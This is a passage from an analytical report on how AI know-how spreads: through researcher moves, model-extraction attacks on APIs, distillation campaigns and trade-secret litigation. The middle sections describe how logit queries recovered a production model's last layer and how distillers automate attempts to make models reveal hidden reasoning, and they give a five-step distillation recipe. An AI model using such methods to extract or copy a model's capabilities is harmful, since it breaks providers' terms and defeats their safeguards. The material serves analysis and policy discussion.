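In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut published a study of where important American semiconductor patents were later cited. They compared the citing patents with control patents of similar age and technology, to account for the industry's clustering in certain places. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, the citing patents were more likely than the controls to come from the same region as the original. Almeida and Kogut then followed the careers of patent holders and found that ideas tended to stay local where engineers moved between local firms. This fits the view that engineers carried the ideas, though a lively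 local industry might also lead to both more job changes and more shared ideas without one causing the other.

In 2011, Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal addressed that problem more directly by measuring how often firms cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring them. They compared the change with that for similar patents whose inventors hadn't joined the firm. Hiring the inventor raised the new employer's citations by about 219%. But almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, and their share didn't fall quickly over time. This suggests that much of the know-how stayed with the recruit, so a lab whose expensive hires leave within a year may lose access to it again.

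*AI Spillover is Different* (2025), one of two studies that look specifically at AI workers, uses about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 to identify 1.2 million people with AI-related jobs. It links two firms if one has hired an AI worker from the other within five years, then estimates how much a firm's productivity rises with the AI investments of the firms it hires from. The estimated benefit is two to three times the equivalent for other information technology. This estimate may include more than know-how, because better-run firms may both attract people from advanced employers and be more productive anyway.

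*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined AI workers' moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers made 56% of the hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. When a firm became one standard deviation more central in the network of these moves, its market value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce. But that might only be because investors like firms that attract famous engineers. The study also defines AI work broadly enough that JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American firms, so the result may be a poor guide to moves between OpenAI and Anthropic.

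Governments can influence these flows by deciding whether to enforce noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for a time. In 1985 Michigan repealed, apparently by accident, an old statute that had banned them. In a 2009 paper, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming treated the repeal as a natural experiment, using patents to track when inventors changed employers and comparing Michigan with states that continued not to enforce noncompetes. Job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to those states. The fall was larger for inventors with skills specific to one firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields, a description that fits many frontier researchers. California, where most American frontier labs are based, does not enforce noncompetes.

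Patents are a poor stand-in for AI know-how. A patent must describe the invention publicly, and a lab would struggle to prove that a patented training method was used inside a rival's data centre, so secrecy is usually the better choice. Labs have little reason to patent data mixtures, and nobody patents the judgement needed to rescue a training run. Patent examiners also add many citations to earlier work that the inventor may never have heard of. The United States normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, more than twice the catch-up lag of six to eight months. The patent studies are good evidence that know-how moves with people, but their percentages can't be applied to model training.

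### Moves across borders

Data on movement between countries often leave out China, the most important case. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a Zeki dataset of about 800,000 AI workers in 115 countries that excludes China. In 2025, however, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

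DeepSeek therefore didn't depend mainly on people who had worked in American labs. A few returnees could still matter a great deal, but time at an American university isn't evidence that someone had access to an American company's secrets. The study counts affiliations, so it can't show what anyone learned at those institutions.

Other Chinese companies have recruited senior people with more direct experience. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. Later that year Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. Both would have known recent methods at their old labs. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Facebook, but those internships ended years before he started the company.

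China has also reportedly tried to stop know-how from leaving. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The same month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affected. DeepSeek continued to publish its methods, so the restrictions would have protected mainly its staff and whatever it left out of its papers.

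### What the new employer doesn't get

A recruit may do less well without old colleagues. Boris Groysberg and his colleagues found that star analysts at investment banks who changed employers did worse for at least five years, though those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied inventors whose collaborators had died early. Eight years after the death, these inventors earned 4% less than similar inventors who hadn't lost a collaborator, and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Much of the value came from working with a particular person, so a lab that hires only one member of a team misses that part. This helps explain why companies try to hire several at once.

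Schneier on Security makes a similar point with different evidence, a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations had greater impact. That finding doesn't show how much one member contributes. As a commenter on the essay replied, Cristiano Ronaldo plays a team sport too, and clubs pay him because he makes the whole team better.

Most employees also know only part of what their lab knows. Buck estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and Buck doesn't, which still leaves out a good deal. A commenter on his post says that reading a lab's internal information is less useful than being able to run experiments and learn from them. A researcher who moves can no longer run the old lab's experiments or question the people who designed them. Some of the settings they remember will be wrong for a new lab with different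 chips and software.

Know-how also doesn't spread as automatically as labs sometimes assume. Buck has heard that while OpenAI was keeping quiet about reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, it wrongly believed that the other companies already knew about it. Researchers were moving between the labs throughout that period.

The methods that researchers remember lose value quickly. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompetes in Britain to keep some departing staff away from competitors for six months or a year on full pay. At the rate of progress that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a complete set of a lab's methods falls behind the current ones by a factor of 6 in a year. By then the new employer may have discovered or read about many of them. The researcher's ability to choose experiments and fix failing runs will lose value much more slowly,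 and the new employer may use it freely.

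## What can outsiders learn from a model they can only query?

A rival that can't hire a lab's researchers can still pay to query its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to a model and receive its reply while the weights stay on the lab's servers. From the replies, an outsider can try to infer how the lab designed the model, calculate some of its weights, or train another model to behave like it, which is called distillation. Inferring the design yields only rough guesses, and researchers have extracted only a small part of any commercial language model's weights. Distillation gives a rival much more, and in 2026 the American government publicly accused Chinese companies of doing it.

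### Guessing at the design

Speed is one clue to a model's size. To write a token (a word or word fragment), the chips have to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. A chip that reads 3.35 terabytes a second can read 70 gigabytes about 48 times a second. An outsider who measures 48 tokens a second might guess that the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. But a model eight times as large, spread over eight such chips, could be about as fast. Speculative decoding and quantization also change the speed, and outsiders can't see whether a lab uses them.

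Test scores are another clue to a model's size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) mentions a 2021 attempt to infer models' sizes by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public. Better training methods have made such comparisons less reliable. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outscored Google's Flan-UL2 with a fifth as many weights.

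### Calculating some of the weights

Carlini and colleagues obtained exact information. A language model ends its calculation for each token with a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer of weights, a matrix W, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

Each set of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of W, which has only as many columns as the model's width. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. It would produce five scores each time, but an outsider who had seen two independent sets could build every later set by adding multiples of those two. Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and widths in the thousands. The researchers sent a model random prompts and counted how many independent sets of scores they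 could collect. They checked the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, and the count stopped at 2,048, the model's actual width.

Commercial APIs did not return complete sets of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the missing scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the width of the much more important GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and the paper estimates that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The attack recovers each layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, so it doesn't reveal the exact original weights.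 OpenAI approved the work on its models in advance and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack revealed little of commercial value. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, the last layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the model, which is not enough to run it. The width doesn't determine a model's total size either. GPT-2 XL is narrower than Pythia 1.4B (1,600 versus 2,048) but has slightly more weights. Still, OpenAI and Google had deliberately kept such details out of their technical reports, and convenience features in their APIs had exposed them anyway.

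An outsider who only wants to reproduce a model's behaviour doesn't need its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes an experiment with commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The researchers sent texts to the APIs and trained versions of BERT, an open model from 2018, to produce the same lists the APIs returned. The copies mimicked the originals closely and cheaply, and making them didn't require knowing how the originals worked inside.

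### How distillation works

Three Google researchers described the classic form of distillation for neural networks in 2015. The weaker model, called the student, learns to match all the probabilities that the stronger model, the teacher, gives to possible answers. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 30%, the student learns both figures. API customers usually see only the word that the teacher chose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, therefore describes today's distillation as a way of making synthetic training data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

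A developer who wanted a better programming model might proceed like this:

1. Collect tasks, such as bug reports together with the faulty code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its replies, with its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Discard the bad replies, for example by running each repaired program and keeping only those that pass their tests.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict every token of the remaining replies.
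5. Test the student, find out what it still does badly and collect more examples of that kind.

In the fourth step, the training software calculates a loss for each token:

loss = −ln(probability that the student gave to the teacher's token)

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The software adjusts the student's weights to lower the average loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

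This procedure works the same way however the teacher acquired its skill. Suppose a lab taught its model to check its own work by rewarding correct answers on a million carefully designed tasks. An outsider sees replies in which the model checks its work, and can train a student to do the same. The replies don't contain the tasks, the graders, the settings or the failed runs. Developers who fine-tuned small models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for example, did not need to know that DeepSeek had trained it with GRPO, and would have followed the same five steps if DeepSeek had used tree search instead.

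Outsiders also use strong models to do research and engineering work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments and advance its research on architectures, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A company that does this gains skilled labour, but it doesn't learn how Anthropic builds its own environments, except where Claude's suggestions happen to resemble them.

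### When a copy is good enough

A rival can use distillation instead of a secret method if the teacher model already has the skill the rival wants, the teacher's text shows that skill, and the student model is strong enough to learn it. Interconnects suggests the gains can be very large for a developer with no training pipeline of its own for that skill. Such a developer can skip much of the search for a method and sell the resulting model without ever knowing the secret one.

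A rival can't overtake the teacher by copying alone, because someone has to produce the better behaviour first. Large-scale reinforcement learning could produce it, but the student has to learn from its own attempts, and the teacher's answers can't replace them. According to Lambert, generating those attempts takes most of the compute. The rival therefore still needs chips and a reinforcement-learning method that works, though distillation may give it a better starting model.

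Even plain imitation takes research. Lambert reports many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A student can also do better than its teacher. He recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and thinks this was largely due to good distillation within Anthropic. But Anthropic had its own methods and full access to both models, which an outsider would not have.

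Distillation also doesn't lower the student's running costs. The teacher's answers don't show how the lab groups requests or saves memory, so the student may cost much more to run than the teacher for the same work.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly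 half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He said foreign companies could then release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

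In early September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

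Anthropic published much larger figures the same month. It accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
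| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that "May to July" means three full months. The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a service reselling access to American models through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect users' exchanges with the models.

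These figures come from Anthropic, which is making the accusation, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls on chips, so it benefits if people believe that Chinese progress depends on American models. The counts also mix different activities. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot, according to Anthropic, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. On the other hand, the counts leave out any traffic that Anthropic didn't notice and any transcripts obtained elsewhere.

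If Moonshot and DeepSeek did forward requests in this way, some people who thought they were testing a Chinese model may have been testing Claude. CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro avoided that problem because CAISI ran the model itself.

When American officials complained at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation in general as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official cited in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's internet regulator did not answer Reuters' questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

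DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American, though its base model would have been trained on any AI-written text already on the web. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about later accusations, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

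Reuters also found evidence that doesn't depend on the American labs by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to generate answers and code for use as training data, and companies selling software to automate the work. Distillation is evidently common in China. The documents are less clear about how much it contributed to any particular frontier model.

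### How much text is 151 million exchanges?

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, too few to pretrain a frontier model. That would be less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported using to pretrain Qwen3, its 2025 model family, and about 2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3.

The estimated 300 billion tokens of replies that Alibaba collected would be a lot of data for post-training. Interconnects puts Olmo 3's dataset of example answers at 20 billion tokens. If Alibaba had discarded nine replies out of ten, it would still have had about 30 billion.

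The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 4–10% of Qwen3's pretraining text. But much of this could be repetition. When a model works on a long programming task, the software usually sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. Counting the full history every time gives an average of 25,500 tokens per exchange, though only 1,000 of them are new.

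Money would hardly have been an obstacle. Anthropic's list price for text written by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba targeted, was $25 per million tokens. At that price, 300 billion tokens would have cost about $7.5 million. The real cost was probably lower, since the agencies describe shared subscriptions bought in bulk and Anthropic describes stolen payment cards.

### Does distillation explain the catch-up?

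The NSA, CISA and the FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI development. This doesn't follow, because a company may spend a few million dollars on something useful and cheap even if it could manage without it.

Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and seven months after R1. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, so the agencies may have meant those. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so the data could have affected only the last part of K3's training. The agencies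 even list gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among those Moonshot supposedly distilled.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gave senators a more cautious assessment in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and get at least some benefit from it. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so quickly. It lets a developer speed up or skip certain stages of training, she said, but can't be used to steal a whole model. She considered several other factors at least as important, and said Chinese researchers are innovative in their own right. She also listed hacking and insiders as threats to American labs' secrets.

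Lambert is sceptical too. He expected the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve post-training but wasn't crucial. He sees distillation partly as a substitute for chips. A lab that has money but can't buy enough processors can pay for an American model's answers, so that the American company's chips generate the lab's training data.

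Both assessments predate the September figures. Anthropic has since counted more than eleven times as many exchanges as it reported in February, and DeepSeek's July traffic alone was about 80 times its earlier total. The argument that the quantities are too small to matter no longer holds for DeepSeek. Lambert's other argument still holds, because a student model needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts however many answers it copies.

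Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improves programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no figures. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 provides some outside evidence. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Z.ai distilled the hacking skills of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, and the US government's testing centre later judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. This suggests that distillation can improve a particular skill quickly, but nobody has tested a version of GLM-5.3 trained without the distilled data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

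Distillation probably gives Chinese labs substantial help with post-training, especially in programming and in long tasks that require tools. It is much less likely to be the core of their work, because they pretrain their own models on trillions of tokens and have published methods, such as GRPO and sparse attention, that nobody could extract from a chatbot's answers.

### What can labs do about it?

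Labs have tried hardest to hide their models' chains of thought. They are valuable training data because they contain steps that the final answer leaves out. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but a student model trained on the reasoning can also learn how to reach it. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of this text since o1. Google at first showed Gemini's full reasoning and then stopped, and Lambert thinks it probably feared distillation. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning as well.

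Outsiders can still learn a model's hidden reasoning if they find a way to make the model reveal it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier reply. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger ones. The original safeguards therefore hid the reasoning of OpenAI's flagship model poorly. The newer result is encouraging, but attackers can try many different requests and reuse the few that work. Anthropic caught one lab making more than 12,000 trial requests, nearly all of which failed, and then basing a larger campaign on the ones that had succeeded.

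Labs also try to keep distillers from getting accounts. Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation, requires some users to prove their identity and bans those who don't. But resellers quickly replace banned accounts. One network that Anthropic described in February managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another group.

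The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse data without telling them. A lab could limit the depth of the model's reasoning, vary its style or send the requests to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This might spoil a training set before the distiller noticed. It would also harm any honest customer the lab suspected by mistake, who wouldn't know to complain. Toner warns more generally that strict measures against distillation tend to flag legitimate use and could make American companies less competitive.

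One company's defences can send distillers to another. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which Z.ai's staff thought were less well protected. Labs therefore have a reason to share what they learn about suspicious accounts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do so to some extent. According to Toner, their lawyers advise them to limit this cooperation in case it breaks competition law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify that labs may work together on defence.

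Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times, this refers to the number of reasoning tokens they extract. Anthropic has restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts and added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. It also caps persistent abusers' usage and charges them for blocked requests.

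If 300 billion tokens fell by 90%, distillers would still get 30 billion, more than the whole Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, while a 99% fall would leave 3 billion. So it matters a lot which end of Anthropic's range is right. The claim also covers only reasoning that Anthropic knows distillers have taken from Claude. Distillers can still collect final answers. They can also buy conversations that other companies have recorded, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks.

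Anthropic says its defences have led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune. It puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

Anthropic's new defences may help show how much distillation matters. If it is the core of Chinese AI development, Chinese models should fall further behind in the months after October 2026, at least in the skills for which Claude was the best teacher model. But the labs may still have enough saved text to train another generation of models, and they can switch to other teacher models. The US government also announced tighter limits on China's access to chips in November, so if Chinese labs slow down, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

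## What can trade-secret law stop?

A lab that loses know-how can sue in federal court under the main American trade-secret statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016. States have similar laws. Companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to a count cited on the legal website Mondaq.

### What counts as misappropriation

A company suing under the DTSA must show that its information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. It must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, of the impropriety.

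A trade secret can be very short. DeepSeek's unusual limit on probability changes was a single number, and an American lab could probably claim a setting like that as a trade secret until it published the number.

Trade-secret law requires a lab to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but it doesn't demand perfect security. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to have staff sign clear confidentiality agreements, give them only the access their jobs require, and check devices and logs when someone leaves. A lab that knows its researchers swap methods with friends at competitors, and does nothing about it, would have a weaker case.

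Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. The DTSA expressly excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering. A comparison with patents helps explain why. A patent owner tells the public how an invention works and in return can stop everyone else from using it for about 20 years, including people who invent it independently. If trade-secret owners, who tell the public nothing, could also stop independent inventors, the first lab to find a training method could keep it from the whole field without explaining it.

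DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore broke no trade-secret law if they read OpenAI's announcement of o1 and worked out the rest themselves. A recent ruling also helps defendants who argue that a supposed secret was easy to discover. In July 2026 a federal appeals court overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. A lab suing in California, which that court covers, may now have to explain why a method was hard to find even though several competitors found it within months. The lab could answer that a method is not "readily ascertainable" if finding it takes months of work on thousands of chips.

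### What a researcher remembers

An employer that can't prove which secrets a researcher remembers might prefer to keep the researcher away from competitors. But Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids noncompete agreements for employees. Since January 2024, employees have been able to sue over such agreements, even ones signed in other states, according to Mondaq.

Some other states let employers get a similar result without a noncompete. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a judge can delay an employee's move if they could hardly do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. In a well-known 1995 case, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for several months. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002 because it would impose a noncompete that the employee had never signed. Under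 the DTSA, federal judges also may not stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Noncompetes therefore still depend mostly on state law.

English courts will enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. That is why Google DeepMind could reportedly use noncompetes in Britain. A noncompete covers remembered ideas as well as files, and the employer doesn't have to show that a departing researcher would disclose anything. But it prevents a new employer from using the researcher's ordinary skill, which trade-secret law isn't meant to do. If a DeepMind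 researcher moved from London to San Francisco, a California court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement.

### Li's presentation to OpenAI

xAI's suit against OpenAI is the case that comes closest to testing whether a lab can sue over a leaked training method. xAI sued in San Francisco in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. It was already suing one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, in a separate case.

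Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Li and another engineer had moved xAI's source code onto their own devices, and xAI said they had met OpenAI's recruiters first. But the judge found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to take the code, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

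xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't have evidence of encouragement until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over documents. This is a real difficulty for any lab, since the proof is usually inside the competitor. Lin was not persuaded. In March she refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more evidence, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

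By the end, xAI's theory had narrowed to a single event. According to Mondaq, Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI alleged that he used it to disclose the company's reinforcement-learning and post-training techniques for Grok 4. A researcher can explain techniques like these in a meeting without handing over a file.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. She found xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential" that Li had supposedly shown or read aloud. This would prove knowledge only if OpenAI's engineers took the word to mean confidential to xAI, when it could have referred to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's recruitment process private. They also had to realise the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. xAI offered no facts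 to rule out an innocent explanation on either point.

Even if Li did disclose secrets, the claim had another problem, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI received what he presented. Lin held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct, not just passive receipt. She drew on an older line of cases, which reasoned that nobody "acquires" something inadvertently and that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. She didn't count asking a candidate about past work as active conduct, because she considered it a routine part of hiring.

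OpenAI could still have been liable if it had knowingly used xAI's methods, but xAI had not shown that it did. Evidence of use would have been in OpenAI's training code and experiment records, which xAI couldn't see. A competitor that hears a valuable method in a job interview therefore takes much less legal risk than the candidate who reveals it. The competitor's risk is small unless the candidate's old employer can show that the competitor sought or used the secret.

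xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed", according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. Clough (2026), in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*, reports xAI's reply that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information. On 30 September a judge refused OpenAI's request, finding that xAI's claims had fallen short but were not objectively specious, as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports. So a lab can lose a case like this without having to pay the other side's lawyers.

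### Apple's better-documented complaint

Apple sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin's second ruling. It also sued two former Apple employees, the engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan. The case is about consumer devices, not AI models, but it shows what a more detailed complaint looks like. The table compares the two companies' allegations, as Mondaq describes them. No court has found Apple's allegations to be true.

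| What the plaintiff has to allege | xAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant actively acquired the secret | OpenAI heard Li's presentation | Liu kept an Apple laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of files after he left; Tan told job candidates to bring parts and prototypes |
| The defendant knew or had reason to know | Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential" | Tan and colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about its security checks on people who leave |
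| Or the defendant used the secret | No facts showing use | OpenAI had a supplier apply Apple's metal-finishing technique and misled it into thinking Apple had agreed |

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had described only "generalized product development categories" and no specific secrets, according to Reuters' *OpenAI seeks dismissal of Apple's trade secrets lawsuit*. Any company that sues must describe its secret precisely enough for a court without giving it away, though courts can seal the details. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thinks at least some of what Apple alleges may be legal, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle* (2026). Apple itself won Hooked Media v. Apple in 2020 on the principle that a company may hire people who remember what they learned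 at a competitor.

Apple has nevertheless got further than xAI. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The promise was voluntary, but the judge can enforce it. Apple has since said, less accurately, that OpenAI was "ordered" to stop using its information.

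OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* (Larson) reports OpenAI's claim that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI also objects that Apple's employment agreements cover almost anything non-public that an employee learns, even if it is not a trade secret. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

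Much of Apple's evidence exists because hardware secrets come as parts, drawings and factory processes, so a candidate who brings a battery to an interview has obviously taken something. It is harder to tell whether a candidate who suggests a different way to grade answers in reinforcement learning has taken anything, because the suggestion may only reflect good judgement.

### Two thousand pages from Google

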